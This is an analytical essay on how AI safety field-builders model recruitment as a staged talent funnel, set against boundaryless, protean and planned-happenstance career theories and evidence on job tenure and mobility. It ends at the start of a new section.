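# Nonlinear career theories and the staged talent funnel in AI safety

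## The staged talent funnel and what it assumes

AI safety is the field of research, engineering and policy work that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Field-building, which some funders call capacity-building, brings people into that field and helps them contribute through courses, fellowships, conferences, career advice and grants. Many field-building organisations plan with a talent funnel (or "pipeline"), a model in which people pass through ordered stages towards a job and fewer remain at each stage. Several theories from career research describe working lives that follow no such order. Boundaryless career theory describes careers that cross employers, protean career theory describes careers that follow the person's own values, and planned happenstance and the chaos theory of careers give a large role to chance. If these theories describe people correctly, it is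 unclear whether anyone should plan by stages.

*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. The guide credits much of this growth to deliberate recruiting and training. Its main evidence is a survey by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, in which over 60% of several hundred people in the field named a particular field-building project as one of the most important influences on their path. This evidence is suggestive, but the survey covered only people who had ended up in the field, so it doesn't show how many others encountered the same projects and went elsewhere.

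### From selling to recruiting

The funnel model comes from business. Many people are interested in a kind of product, some of them read about a particular version, some of those buy it, and some buyers come back. A company uses the model to work out what each of its projects is for. An interesting blog brings new people to the website, whereas an easy payment page matters only to people who are about to buy. If the payment page works well but nobody visits the site, the company should work on an earlier stage of the funnel.

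The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports a community of people trying to do as much good as they can, borrowed this model for its planning and described it to supporters in its *CEA update, May 2018*. In the charity's version, the stages are degrees of engagement with the community, and each project is meant to move people from one stage to the next. The charity noted that community members affect how engaged other members become, whereas customers seldom influence each other much. It put most of its effort near the bottom of the funnel, on people who already contributed and who it thought were willing and able to work full time on pressing problems.

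The same charity had a second model, a set of concentric circles with the most engaged people in the middle. *Models of Community Building* explains that the circles describe the community, while the funnel sets out plans for drawing people inwards. It adds that each of the charity's models hides important issues.

Field-builders in AI safety now draw a longer version. Roman Ross, one of 27 residents at a three-month programme for generalists in Berkeley, spent the summer of 2026 studying the whole talent pipeline, as he recounts in *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. The longer version has four stages. People first discover AI safety through a video, a book, a student group or a friend. Some of them come to care enough to consider working on it, often after a conference or retreat where they meet others with the same worry. They then gain skills and context ("upskilling"),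 usually through a fellowship with a mentor. Finally, they choose a job.

A "leak" on this map is a stage that works less well than it could and that some effort might improve. For example, someone watches a documentary about AI risk and nobody tells her where to learn more. A fellowship turns down most of its applicants, and some of them get discouraged and stop applying anywhere. Some people who finish a fellowship start another because jobs are hard to get. The proposed fixes often take little effort; for example, a rejection letter could list suitable courses. The harm each leak does to the field is much less clear, since field-builders broadly agree on some leaks and only suspect others.

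### The arithmetic

Each step has a conversion rate, the share of people at one stage who reach the next. Multiplying the number who enter by all the rates gives the number of hires:

H = N × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

Here N is the number of people who enter at the top, r₁ to rₖ are the conversion rates of the successive steps, and H is the number of hires.

In an invented example, 1,000 people hear of AI safety and 20% of them (200) take a course. A quarter of those (50) enter a mentored programme, and employers hire 40% of that group. So H = 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 20 hires, or 2% of the original 1,000.

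Which stage should a planner improve? The formula is a product, so doubling any single rate doubles the hires, and so does doubling the number of people who hear. Looking at hires alone, the planner has no reason to prefer one stage to another. The difference lies in what each change requires along the way (all figures again invented):

| Change | People on the course | People in the programme | Hires |
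|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| 2,000 people hear instead of 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 40 |
| Course uptake rises from 20% to 40% | 400 | 100 | 40 |
| Programme entry rises from 25% to 50% | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| Hiring rate rises from 40% to 80% | 200 | 50 | 40 |

Improving the last step takes only 20 more job offers to people who have already finished the programme, whereas improving the first step takes 200 more course places, 50 more programme places and the same 20 job offers. Late improvements therefore look inexpensive, but they have less room to grow. A hiring rate of 40% can rise to at most two and a half times its current level, while a course uptake of 20% could in principle rise fivefold. The planner has to compare how far each rate can rise with what raising it would cost, including the cost of serving the extra people at every later stage.

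*A model of an EA group*, a guide for student organisers in effective altruism, applies this reasoning to how organisers spend their time. An organiser might be able to help a committed member write a detailed career plan in the time it takes to persuade one newcomer that the ideas are reasonable. The guide proposes a measure for each stage (attendance at introductory events, one-to-one meetings, members with career plans) and suggests that a group could double its impact with no extra resources by choosing its activities better, though it offers no data to support this. It also warns that optimising for the measures can make them less useful. For example, handing out books to people who do not want them improves the numbers but does little good.

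MATS, a research fellowship that places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, published the figures for its summer 2026 round in *How many applicants made it to each stage?* Out of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed the first screen and 804 reached the stage at which applicants choose mentors. The mentors' teams advanced 519 of these to a work test or interview, ranked 189 and made offers to 126. The pass rates for the five stages were 90.4%, 40.4%, 64.6%, 36.4% and 66.7%, which multiply to an overall offer rate of 5.7%.

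A low conversion rate, such as the 40.4% or the 36.4%, may mean that a stage works badly or only that places are scarce, and a planner can't tell which from the count alone. MATS deliberately cut the pool sharply after the first screen, to a size that mentors could review. With about 120 places to fill, it couldn't have accepted all 519 promising applicants as fellows, however well its selection process worked.

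A conversion rate also doesn't measure what a programme caused. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people, and 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of them now work in the field full time, a conversion rate of about 14%. Some of those people would have joined the field without a course, so the guide assumes that the courses made each of them only around 10% more likely to join. This reduces BlueDot's own contribution to the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% figure has not been measured, but some adjustment is needed because the funnel records only who passed through it, and estimating impact also requires knowing who would have passed anyway.

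### Five assumptions

Planners who use the formula to decide where to spend money usually take five things for granted.

The staged talent funnel assumes a fixed order, with the course before the programme and the programme before the job. Educators have argued for years about this assumption in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). *Problematizing the STEM Pipeline Metaphor* (Cannady, Greenwald and Harris, 2014) describes the pipeline as the dominant way of understanding STEM careers and making policy about them. It identifies two assumptions behind the metaphor, one of which is that a career consists of necessary, sequential steps. Yet a person can see a job advertisement, apply, be rejected for lack of background, and only then take a first course. Even *A model of an EA group* calls its own stages "somewhat arbitrary" and says that not everyone needs all of them.

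The funnel assumes that everyone enters at the top. N is the number of people who hear of the field and start down the route. If an AI safety organisation directly recruits a security engineer who has spent fifteen years at a bank, that adds one to H but doesn't change N. If five such people joined the 20 hires in the invented example, a planner who divided all hires by all entrants would get 2.5% instead of 2% and credit the courses with recruits who never took one. Late entry is common in STEM degrees. The Heldrich Center's *New Research Finds College STEM Pathways Are a Two-Way Street* (2026) summarises a study by Hal Salzman, Daniel Douglas and Khudodod Khudododov, who followed two cohorts of American students from their first year of college to a bachelor's degree. Nearly one in five STEM graduates had started in another subject or undeclared.

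The funnel assumes that people move in only one direction, towards the job. The formula has no term for a researcher who leaves for a government post and comes back five years later, so a planner will probably count her once as a departure and once as a new arrival. People who go from one fellowship to the next are just as hard to place, because they have stayed in the funnel without advancing.

The staged funnel treats leaving as a loss. The student organisers' guide says that groups should always avoid leakage, although it grants that anyone with limited time will lose some people. In the STEM study, about a third of the students who meant to take a STEM degree graduated in something else, and the Heldrich Center argues that policymakers have wrongly treated such moves as wasted talent. Its summary also claims that newcomers fully replaced the leavers, but newcomers made up only a fifth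 of the STEM graduates, and replacing a lost third would have required them to make up a third. The point about waste still holds, because whether a departure is a loss depends on what the person does next. Someone who takes an AI safety course and then goes to work for a regulator has left the funnel but may still use everything she learned.

Finally, the funnel assumes that its rates stay stable. A forecast for next year depends on last year's rates holding, and a plan to expand depends on them holding with more people. In the invented example, if course uptake doubles to 400 people while the programme keeps its 50 places, programme entry falls from 25% to 12.5% and hires stay at 20. One programme's rates are also a poor guide to another's. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a survey of what field-builders have published on hiring, cites MATS's report that 80% of its alumni from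 before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but cautions that MATS is prestigious and may place its fellows better than most. The same survey projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026, so a forecast that applied the 80% to all of them could be wrong by hundreds of people.

In the 1980s the US National Science Foundation assumed that a fixed percentage of students would enter science and engineering, and projected a shortfall of 675,000 graduates by 2006. New laws in the early 1990s brought in many more international students, and the projected shortfall did not occur.

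### A population and a working life

A funnel describes how many people entered a programme and how many reached each stage, whereas a career theory tries to explain why one person's working life took the course it did. Claims about the two are easy to confuse. Actuaries know roughly how many people in a thousand will die next year without knowing which ones, or of what. Similarly, a field-builder could learn that 20 of 1,000 newcomers end up with jobs, even if each of those 20 got there in a different and unforeseeable way.

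Confusing population patterns with individual paths leads to mistakes in both directions. An adviser who tells every newcomer to take the course, then the programme, then apply is prescribing the most common route to everyone, including people such as a fifty-year-old lawyer who may have no use for the first two steps. A critic makes the opposite mistake by collecting examples of nonlinear careers and concluding that conversion rates mean nothing.

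Theories of nonlinear careers developed in opposition to older theories of the person, not to funnels. The oldest of these treats a career as a match between a person and a line of work. In *Choosing a Vocation*, Parsons (1909) wanted to replace what he saw as the haphazard way young people drifted into work. He thought that to choose wisely, people needed to understand themselves clearly (their aptitudes, interests, resources and limitations), know what different lines of work demand and offer, and reason soundly about how the two fit together. Parsons died before the book came out, and Briddick, in a review of it, credits E. G. Williamson with later making its ideas into one of the first theories of the counselling profession.

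In 1959 the American psychologist John Holland introduced terms for describing the match between people and work. He came to sort both people and working environments into six types: realistic (practical, good with tools), investigative, artistic, social, enterprising and conventional. People look for environments that suit their type, and the closer the fit, the more satisfied they should be and the longer they should stay. A counsellor can give someone a questionnaire, identify their leading types and look up occupations with a similar profile.

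Donald Super, another American psychologist, objected to treating career choice as a single event. From the 1950s he described it as developing through life stages: growth in childhood, exploration from about 15 to 24, establishment to about 44, maintenance to about 64, and then decline, which later versions call disengagement. Through these stages people form an idea of who they are and try to put it into practice in their work. Super's stages somewhat resemble a funnel's, but they describe one person's life, and nobody has to drop out for the next stage to begin. He later accepted that people who change jobs may go through exploration and establishment again, at any age.

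## Boundaryless and protean careers

Parsons, Holland and Super wrote about the relationship between a person and an occupation. Management researchers later turned to the employer, and often treated a career as a series of promotions within one large organisation. In August 1993 Michael Arthur and Robert DeFillippi convened a symposium on a different kind of career at a meeting of the Academy of Management. The meeting took its theme from Jack Welch, then chief executive of General Electric, who wanted a "boundaryless" company in which employees talked to whoever could help them, in any department. Arthur and DeFillippi thought people could manage their own careers in the same spirit.

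The management scholar Douglas Hall had described a similar idea, the protean career, in 1976. Writers on careers often discuss the two together, but boundaryless career theory is mostly about movement between employers, while protean career theory is about who directs a career and by what standard. A planner who confuses them may expect every self-directed professional to be ready to leave her job for AI safety, and the evidence gives little support for that.

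### Careers beyond one employer

In 1994 DeFillippi and Arthur defined boundaryless careers as "sequences of job opportunities that go beyond the boundaries of single employment settings". *Career Boundarylessness and Career Success*, a review of 61 empirical studies, still uses their definition. The wording is loose, since a person can have opportunities beyond their employer without ever taking one.

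Two years later Arthur and Denise Rousseau edited *The Boundaryless Career*, which contrasted the new kind of career with the "organisational" career inside a single employer. They gave "boundaryless career" six meanings, which Gubler, Arnold and Coombs later turned into a questionnaire in *Organizational boundaries and beyond*. The examples in the table come partly from the book and partly from *The evolution of the boundaryless career concept*, in which Sullivan and Arthur (2006) described people they had met through research and consulting.

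| Meaning of "boundaryless" | Example |
|---|---|
| Moving between separate employers | An engineer who works for one Silicon Valley firm after another |
| Drawing recognition and market value from outside the present employer | An academic or a carpenter |
| Relying on outside networks or information | An estate agent |
| Breaking with the usual assumptions about hierarchy and promotion | A manager who takes lateral moves (to jobs at about the same level) in order to learn |
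| Turning down career opportunities for personal or family reasons | A father who refuses promotion to spend more time with his children |
| Expecting a boundaryless future whatever the constraints | A manager whom colleagues think stuck, but who believes other firms would want her skills |

Arthur and Rousseau saw independence from organisations' traditional career arrangements as common to all of these meanings. But by this list, a father who turns down a promotion and stays where he is has a boundaryless career, and so does the Silicon Valley engineer. Almost any working life fits at least one of the meanings, which makes the concept hard to test. Feldman and Ng complained in 2007 that the concept had itself become "somewhat boundaryless", and Gubler and colleagues quote the remark with approval.

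DeFillippi and Arthur also named three competencies that people need to manage such a career. Knowing why is a person's motivation and sense of identity. Knowing how is skill and expertise, including tacit knowledge. Knowing whom covers relationships and reputation, which bring information and openings. Suppose a hospital statistician is considering a career in AI safety. She knows why if she can say what draws her to the problem and whether it would still draw her in three years. She knows how if her experience of designing trials would help a team that evaluates AI models. She knows whom if a former colleague on such a team can tell her what it lacks.

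The competencies can build on one another. For example, someone who wants fresh experience may take on a harder project and meet new people through it. In a 2003 study that Sullivan and Arthur cite, Eby, Butts and Lockwood found that people with more of each competency reported more career success and thought themselves more marketable, both inside and outside their organisation. These outcomes were self-reported, so the study is only weak evidence that the competencies help people get jobs.

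### Moving and feeling able to move

By the late 1990s, researchers had largely reduced the six meanings of "boundaryless career" to one, which they measured by counting changes of employer. Sullivan's 1999 review found sixteen studies of people crossing physical boundaries (between firms, occupations or levels) and only three of relationships across those boundaries. Job changes are easier to measure than how free someone feels.

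To restore the balance, Sullivan and Arthur separated physical mobility, the actual crossing of boundaries, from psychological mobility, a person's perception that she is able to cross them. Each is a matter of degree. A career therefore has a position on two scales, and nobody has to decide whether it is boundaryless or not. The corners of the resulting grid look like this:

| | Low physical mobility | High physical mobility |
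|---|---|---|
| **Low psychological mobility** | A NASA engineer whose knowledge no other employer needs, and who has little wish to leave | A young traveller who takes temporary jobs as a waiter to see the world |
| **High psychological mobility** | A respected academic or a skilled nurse who could easily move but stays | A chef who learns something at each of several restaurants and then opens his own |

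No corner is inherently the best. The NASA engineer has a secure job that he enjoys, while a bank employee in the same corner may lose her job and her friends in a merger. One programmer kept changing employers for the highest pay but relied on the same old skills, and each year fewer companies ran the systems he knew. A research chemist was so sure of her abilities that she lost touch with her field after her employer moved her to unrelated work. She still thought she could change employers, but others no longer wanted to hire her.

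Sullivan and Arthur also proposed that people usually increase one kind of mobility at a time. Someone in a narrow job might first learn, perhaps from a career coach, that her skills would transfer, and only later look for an employer who would make better use of them. Sullivan and Arthur offered this without data, as a proposition for others to test. If they are right, an experienced professional who has never considered AI safety may need convincing that her skills apply before any job advertisement will interest her.

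### The protean career

Hall named the protean career after Proteus, a sea god in Greek myth who could change his shape, and described it as "a process which the person, not the organization, is managing". The person also sets the measure of success, which is a psychological sense of having achieved what they care about, whereas an organisation would count salary and rank. Hall restated the idea in 2004 and named freedom and growth as its core values.

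The protean career concept has two parts. Self-direction means taking responsibility for one's own career decisions and acting on them. Being driven by values means using one's own values to guide those decisions. Hall, Yip and Doiron (2018), in *Protean Careers at Work*, compare self-direction to agency and describe values as what drives it. A person can have either without the other. An employee with firm convictions who waits for her manager to act on them has values without self-direction, and Hall and Jon Briscoe warned that this can make people rigid. In two studies cited in the same review, self-direction and values together were a better predictor of how well people responded to change than either was alone.

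Hall's definition counts only intrinsic values, such as autonomy, meaning and growth. A trader who carefully plans every step of his career to get rich is self-directed and follows his own values, but he falls outside the definition because wealth isn't an intrinsic value.

Two invented cases show how much protean and boundaryless careers can differ. Daniel, a consultant, has had five employers in ten years. Twice he followed a manager who took him along, and the other times a recruiter offered him a better salary. His physical mobility is high, but his career is hardly protean because he has never asked himself what he wants to work on. Maria's career is protean, although she has never changed employer. In fifteen years on the same bank's security team, she has picked her own projects, taught herself cryptography in the evenings, and refused a management post because she would have had to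 give up research.

A schoolteacher in Sullivan and Arthur's paper is harder to classify. She changes jobs at short notice whenever her partner's career takes him somewhere new. If she moves reluctantly, she is following someone else's goals, but if she has decided that her family comes first, she may be living by her own values more consistently than Daniel ever has. Her CV would look the same in both cases, because a CV shows a recruiter what moves a person made but not who directed them or why.

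*The Interplay of Boundaryless and Protean Careers* (Briscoe and Hall, 2006) combines the two theories by classifying people on physical mobility, psychological mobility, self-direction and values. Rating each as high or low gives sixteen profiles. "Solid Citizens", who score high on the protean measures but seldom change employer, resemble Maria. "Protean Career Architects" score high on everything, including physical mobility. Hall and colleagues report that when Kuron and colleagues compared the two types in 2016, the Architects did not generally score higher on belief in their own abilities, sense of control over their lives or commitment to their organisation. In that study, at least, people who moved didn't seem to have a better attitude to their careers than people who stayed.

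### Whether the scales measure separate things

Most research on these theories relies on questionnaires that Briscoe, Hall and Frautschy DeMuth published in 2006. Their protean scale has fourteen items, eight on self-direction and six on values. Their boundaryless scale has thirteen items. Eight measure a "boundaryless mindset", a liking for work with people outside one's own organisation, and five measure "organisational mobility preference", the wish to change employers. The mobility items are worded in terms of wanting to stay, so researchers reverse their scores.

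Researchers usually check a scale's reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people answer all the items consistently, and they often treat about 0.7 as adequate. Hall and colleagues averaged the published alphas for the protean scale and got 0.76 for self-direction and 0.71 for values. In some non-Western samples, the values items did not emerge cleanly as a separate dimension, and two validation studies found that splitting them into moral behaviour and the pursuit of personally valued goals fitted the data best.

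Gubler and colleagues point out a more basic problem with the boundaryless scale, which is that its items hardly cover unconventional views of promotion, refusing opportunities for family reasons or expecting a boundaryless future. The mindset items also measure whether people enjoy projects with outside partners, while Sullivan and Arthur used psychological mobility to mean the belief that one could leave. The NASA engineer might well enjoy such projects without having anywhere else to go.

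Gubler and colleagues therefore wrote 34 new or adapted items to cover the original meanings and surveyed IT staff at ten organisations in Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom, receiving 1,708 usable replies. They kept the fifteen items that grouped clearly, which formed five factors. Four were preferences for changing employer, changing location, changing occupation and working beyond one's organisation, and the fifth was a readiness to reject opportunities for personal reasons. Types of employee differed little in their preference for changing employer, the subject of most earlier research, but much more in their willingness to relocate and to turn down a career opportunity for the sake of their private lives.

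In *Protean and boundaryless career orientations*, Wiernik and Kostal (2019) examined whether being protean is a separate attitude from being boundaryless. Their meta-analysis pooled results from 135 samples, covering 45,288 people in 35 countries. People who scored high on self-direction also tended to score high on values and on boundaryless mindset, so one underlying attitude may account for all of these scores. Wiernik and Kostal named it proactive career orientation. The wish to change employers was only weakly related to it.

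They therefore proposed redrawing the line between the theories:

| Questionnaire measure | Original theory | Wiernik and Kostal's grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Protean | Proactive career orientation |
| Being driven by values | Protean | Proactive career orientation |
| Boundaryless mindset | Boundaryless | Proactive career orientation |
| Organisational mobility preference | Boundaryless | Preference for physical mobility |

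On this view, the scales distinguish people who take charge of their careers from people who like to change employers, and the labels "protean" and "boundaryless" don't match that distinction. *Proactive career orientation and physical mobility preference* (2021) tested this view against employees' satisfaction, commitment and intention to leave, and supported it. Employees with a boundaryless mindset were more intrinsically motivated and more active in developing their careers, while those who preferred to change employers were more extrinsically motivated and tended to react to circumstances.

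Rodrigues, Butler and Guest (2018), in *Antecedents of protean and boundaryless career orientations*, defend the older division between the two orientations. They surveyed 796 final-year students at a London university shortly before graduation and again about a year later. Students who thought themselves employable and had useful contacts tended to show both orientations later. A positive view of oneself (high self-esteem, low anxiety and a sense of control) had a negative direct effect on the boundaryless orientation, though it also raised that orientation indirectly by making students feel more employable. It had no such negative effect on the protean orientation, which suggests that the two orientations have at least partly different sources.

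The two positions differ less than they seem to. Wiernik and Kostal never claimed that a preference for mobility was the same as self-direction, and a boundaryless measure should differ more from a protean one the more weight it gives to changing employers. Their analysis makes it hard to defend the practice of adding mindset and mobility preference together and calling the total "boundaryless".

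### Attitudes and success

In Wiernik and Kostal's data, protean and boundaryless attitudes predicted how actively people managed their careers and how satisfied they were with them. They were less strongly related to objective success, such as pay and promotion, and to actual moves. The attitudes were strongly related to personality traits, particularly proactivity and confidence in one's own abilities.

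It would be easy to read the findings on satisfaction as evidence that mobile people do better. For that to follow, the attitude would have to lead people to move, and moving would have to make them more successful. The meta-analysis already casts doubt on the first step, because the attitudes predicted moves poorly. On the second step a correlation between an attitude scale and satisfaction says nothing, since neither of them records a move. (What happens to people who do change employer or field is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

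The correlation may not even mean that the attitude raises satisfaction. Confident people may agree with statements such as "I am in charge of my career" and also rate their careers favourably. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that confidence correlates 0.6 with the attitude and 0.5 with satisfaction, and that nothing else connects the attitude to satisfaction. The attitude and satisfaction will then correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, although changing someone's attitude would not change their satisfaction. Measuring both on the same questionnaire can raise the correlation further, because someone in a good mood may give higher answers throughout.

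Career success can also lead to these attitudes, since a person whose career has gone well has good reason to feel in charge of it. The London students partly fit this pattern, as those who felt employable before they graduated were more likely to hold both attitudes a year later.

Some studies offer stronger evidence than a single survey. Hall and colleagues cite Herrmann and colleagues, who found that the protean attitude still predicted career satisfaction after controlling for how proactive people were in general. They also cite Hirschi and colleagues, who measured people more than once and found that the attitude predicted later confidence and clarity of identity. These results make it more likely that the attitude has some effect of its own, though mainly on how people see themselves and their careers.

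Results for the preference for mobility are less encouraging. *Career Boundarylessness and Career Success* covers six studies of the boundaryless attitudes, most of them small. Among 150 Spanish professionals, those who wanted to change employers were less satisfied with their careers. In a Belgian sample, such people were also less satisfied and had fewer promotions, but among 116 German employees they had higher salaries. Boundaryless mindset was mostly associated with good outcomes, such as promotions and finding work after unemployment, though it was unrelated to satisfaction among the Spanish professionals. According to the review, much of the wider literature on mobility relies on correlations or one-off surveys and cannot support strong causal conclusions.

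Li, Goering and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the career and job outcomes of contemporary career attitudes*, offer an explanation for why wanting to change employers is worse for people than wanting to direct their own careers. Employers still shape careers to a large extent, through training, promotion and pay that rises with service, though individuals have gained some control. The researchers therefore predicted that an attitude would help people less the more it discounts the employer's role, and their meta-analysis generally supported this. Someone who directs her own development can use her employer's training budget, whereas someone who always prefers the next employer may leave before she benefits from the training.

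This explanation assumes that employers have stopped offering long careers. If they had, people who prefer to move between employers should earn more than they do.

### Have careers become boundaryless?

Supporters of the new theories often presented them as descriptions of historical change. In this account, global competition led companies to cut jobs and layers of management in the 1980s, mass lay-offs in the 1990s broke the old bargain of loyalty for job security, and people have had to manage their own careers ever since. Hall and colleagues give an updated version that includes the gig economy.

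Economists can check the claim with job tenure, the length of time a person has been with an employer. If employers and employees now part sooner, tenure should have fallen. Ann Huff Stevens looked at how long American men aged 58 to 62 had spent in their longest job. The average was 21.9 years in 1969 and 21.4 years in 2002. In both years, about half had spent at least twenty years with one employer. Klein (2007), in *What Job Instability?*, used her study to challenge what he called a truism among management scholars, that jobs had become less secure.

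Studying men near retirement is useful because their careers are nearly complete. But men who were about sixty in 2002 had started work around 1960, long before the upheavals of the 1980s and 1990s that were supposed to have ended the traditional career. The comparison is evidence against the idea that those upheavals had wiped out long employment by 2002, but it is weak evidence about people who took their first job in the 1990s. It also leaves out women.

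Rodrigues and Guest (2010), in *Have careers become boundaryless?*, drew on a wider body of research on job stability and concluded that the evidence did not support a collapse of the traditional career. Other economists' findings are mixed, though many studies of rich countries have found no overall rise in instability. Zheren Li notes in a Carleton University blog post that median job tenure in the United States hardly changed between 2008 and 2018. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, it was 4.1 years in January 2008 and 4.2 in January 2018. By January 2024 it had fallen slightly, to 3.9 years.

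A steady median job tenure can hide changes that cancel out, such as men's jobs becoming shorter while women's become longer. An ageing workforce raises the median even if people of every age move as often as before, because older workers have had more time to build up tenure. Recessions can raise it too, since firms stop hiring and often dismiss the newest staff first. The figures still make it hard to believe that most people have moved from one kind of career to another, though they don't rule out changes within particular groups.

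Tenure figures don't support the idea of a golden age of lifelong jobs either. Median tenure is about four years, so around half of employees have been with their employer for less time than that. Changing employers is common, and was already common before anyone called careers boundaryless. Many people move several times when young and then stay somewhere for decades, so short and long jobs can both be common in the same labour market.

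IT has a reputation for high turnover, so the IT staff in Gubler and colleagues' survey should have been the theory's best case. On average, they had been with their current employer for 8.5 years. In the five years before the survey, they had changed employer an average of 0.68 times, or about once every seven years, and had changed jobs inside an organisation nearly twice as often. They put the chance of still being with the same employer in a year at 79%. Guest and Rodrigues (2014), in *Beyond the duality between bounded and boundaryless careers*, found the lack of boundary-crossing in this group striking.

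Careers at the top of business are also often traditional. *Career Boundarylessness and Career Success* describes a study of the chief executives of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, which found that most had risen steadily within one company. It also describes a study of 56 women in senior finance jobs. Some had moved between firms and occupations, but most had either risen within their companies or started their own.

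The tenure figures show no sign of a growing pool of professionals who move between employers and want a new cause, which AI safety could recruit from. But millions of people change employers every year, as they always have, and some of them have skills the field could use.

### Boundaries that remain

Inkson, Gunz and colleagues (2012) argued in *Boundaryless Careers* that even a large rise in job changes would not have made careers boundaryless. People who change employers still cross boundaries, and these determine who can move and what they must give up to do so. By celebrating individual choice, the theory drew attention away from class, gender, age, occupational rules and the structure of labour markets. It also paid little attention to people who had no choice. People who move voluntarily are often professionals, technicians and managers with marketable skills, while those who move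 because they were dismissed tend to have fewer skills and fewer resources.

Gunz, Evans and Jalland had made the point in 2000 by comparing Silicon Valley with Canadian biotechnology. Silicon Valley had many closely linked firms near one another, so an engineer who left one could soon find work at another. Canadian biotechnology had fewer firms, looser links and much longer projects. A scientist there with the same talent and attitude had fewer places to go, which a questionnaire about her attitudes would not reveal.

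Employers can also put up boundaries against people who have changed jobs often. King, Burke and Pemberton studied job candidates in British IT, and *Career Boundarylessness and Career Success* reports that those who had worked for more employers or in more industries were less likely to be shortlisted for permanent posts. For temporary posts, the number of industries made no difference. Working for many firms thus seems to have made it harder to return to the secure jobs that the theory predicted would disappear, though candidates with many past employers may also have differed in other ways.

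Career boundaries shift over a lifetime. Yao, Thorn and Doherty interviewed 31 Chinese expatriates, for whom moving abroad had seemed easy early on. As they grew older and came under pressure to marry, have children and look after their parents, many began to think about returning to China and building a career inside an organisation. Okay-Somerville and Scholarios studied young British graduates who had taken jobs below their level. Some of these jobs were in good organisations and later helped the graduates get better jobs. Guest and Rodrigues, who report both studies, conclude that researchers need to follow boundaries over time, because a boundary that holds someone back at first may later help them move.

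Boundaries can also be useful. In an occupation with clear limits, people know what counts as progress, which qualifications they need and who their colleagues are. Gubler and colleagues repeat an argument that careers could not develop without any boundaries. A student who finds no agreed route from a course to a job in AI safety might agree. *Bounded or boundaryless?*, a study of professional pharmacists, found that several kinds of boundary shaped careers and argued that these had been missed because the long debate focused too narrowly on organisations.

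Arthur answered the critics in 2014 with *The boundaryless career at 20*, which traces the idea back to earlier work on "organisational careers" by Edgar Schein and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Arthur thought this work was broader than its label suggested, since it treated a career as an individual's journey through work, which need not depend on one employer. He conceded that research on boundaryless careers had concentrated too narrowly on changes of employer. But he said he had always meant the concept broadly, and that it overlapped heavily with the accepted definition of a career as a sequence of work experiences over time. He argued that the boundaryless career had served as an antithesis to the organisational one, and that researchers should now combine the two ideas. In time, he suggested, they might drop both adjectives and just talk about careers.

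This reply deals well with the complaint that boundaries still exist, since a sequence of work experiences can run into them. Sullivan and Arthur had already included the NASA engineer, who has very little mobility of either kind. But a concept that covers every career cannot also describe a new kind of career. If careers are boundaryless to varying degrees, the historical claim has to be that they have become more so, and the tenure figures give that claim little support.

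The remaining claims are more modest and probably more useful. People can take charge of their careers while staying with one employer, and those who leave may be following someone else's plan. How far people can move also depends on circumstances they didn't choose, including the number of employers nearby, their profession's rules for shortlisting candidates and their parents' age.

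## Planned happenstance and preparing for chance

Protean and boundaryless career theories don't help much in explaining a career that depended on a chance event, such as a colleague falling ill or a stranger mentioning a vacancy. Akkermans, Seibert and Mol (2018) note in *Tales of the unexpected* that researchers seemed to lose interest in such events as the two theories became popular, because both emphasized what individuals can control.

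Career counsellors stayed interested in chance because their clients kept telling them about chance events. In *Planned Happenstance* (1999), Mitchell, Levin and Krumboltz urged counsellors to treat chance as a normal part of a career. They argued that unplanned events influence nearly everyone's working life, and that people can learn to create, notice and use such events.

The name sounds like a contradiction, but "planned" describes what the person does and "happenstance" describes what comes of it. Nobody can plan to sit next to a future employer at dinner, though anyone can decide to go to more dinners. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each conversation with a stranger in some field has a 5% chance of leading to something useful. Someone who has one such conversation will probably get nothing. The chance that at least one of twenty conversations leads somewhere is 1 − 0.95²⁰,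 or about 64%, even though no single conversation has become any more predictable. (The sum treats the conversations as independent. Twenty people from the same office would mostly know the same things, so the true figure for them would be lower.)

### Five skills

Mitchell and her colleagues named five skills for dealing with chance. *Krumboltz's theory of planned happenstance*, a guide from the New Zealand government's Tahatū Career Navigator, defines them. Curiosity is exploring new experiences, persistence is pushing through setbacks, flexibility is adapting to change, optimism is believing in possibilities, and risk-taking is acting even when the outcome is uncertain.

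Curiosity leads a person to go places and try things that her work does not require, so she encounters more unplanned events. Flexibility, optimism and risk-taking help her act on those events. She needs persistence because most conversations and experiments will come to nothing.

Some of the five may not be skills. People can practise asking strangers questions, but optimism looks more like a temperament and may be harder for counsellors to teach.

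### One client and four steps

The 1999 paper sets out four steps for a counsellor. An invented example shows how they work. Ruth, a 41-year-old insurance claims investigator, is bored and asks a counsellor for a test to find out what she should do next.

To make chance seem normal, the counsellor first goes through Ruth's history for unplanned events and what she did about them. Ruth thinks she fell into her job, because an agency sent her to an insurer for two weeks when she was 23. The counsellor asks how two weeks turned into eighteen years. Ruth remembers that she had noticed some duplicate invoices and asked to follow the case up, which was her own response to a chance placement.

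In the second step, the counsellor helps Ruth turn curiosity into chances to learn. Ruth has been reading about documents that fraudsters forge with AI tools. The counsellor asks what puzzles her about it and how she might find out more, not whether it could be a career. Ruth decides to take a short course in digital forensics and to look through the suspicious files her colleagues have set aside.

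The third step is to produce desirable chance events. The counsellor asks Ruth what luck she would like to have and what she could do now to make it more likely. She would like somebody who works on detecting forgeries to ask for her help. Such people don't know she exists, so she plans to offer to give a talk to a local association of fraud investigators.

Two weeks later, Ruth has not offered to speak. The fourth step deals with blocks to action, and hers is a belief that nobody will listen to a speaker without a computing degree. The counsellor treats this as a guess and asks her for the smallest thing she could do to test it. She emails the organiser before she leaves his office.

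The theory does not predict whether a researcher in the audience at Ruth's talk will need someone with her experience. This makes it hard to refute with a single case, because if nothing comes of the talk, a counsellor can always say that she should give another.

### What happenstance learning theory added

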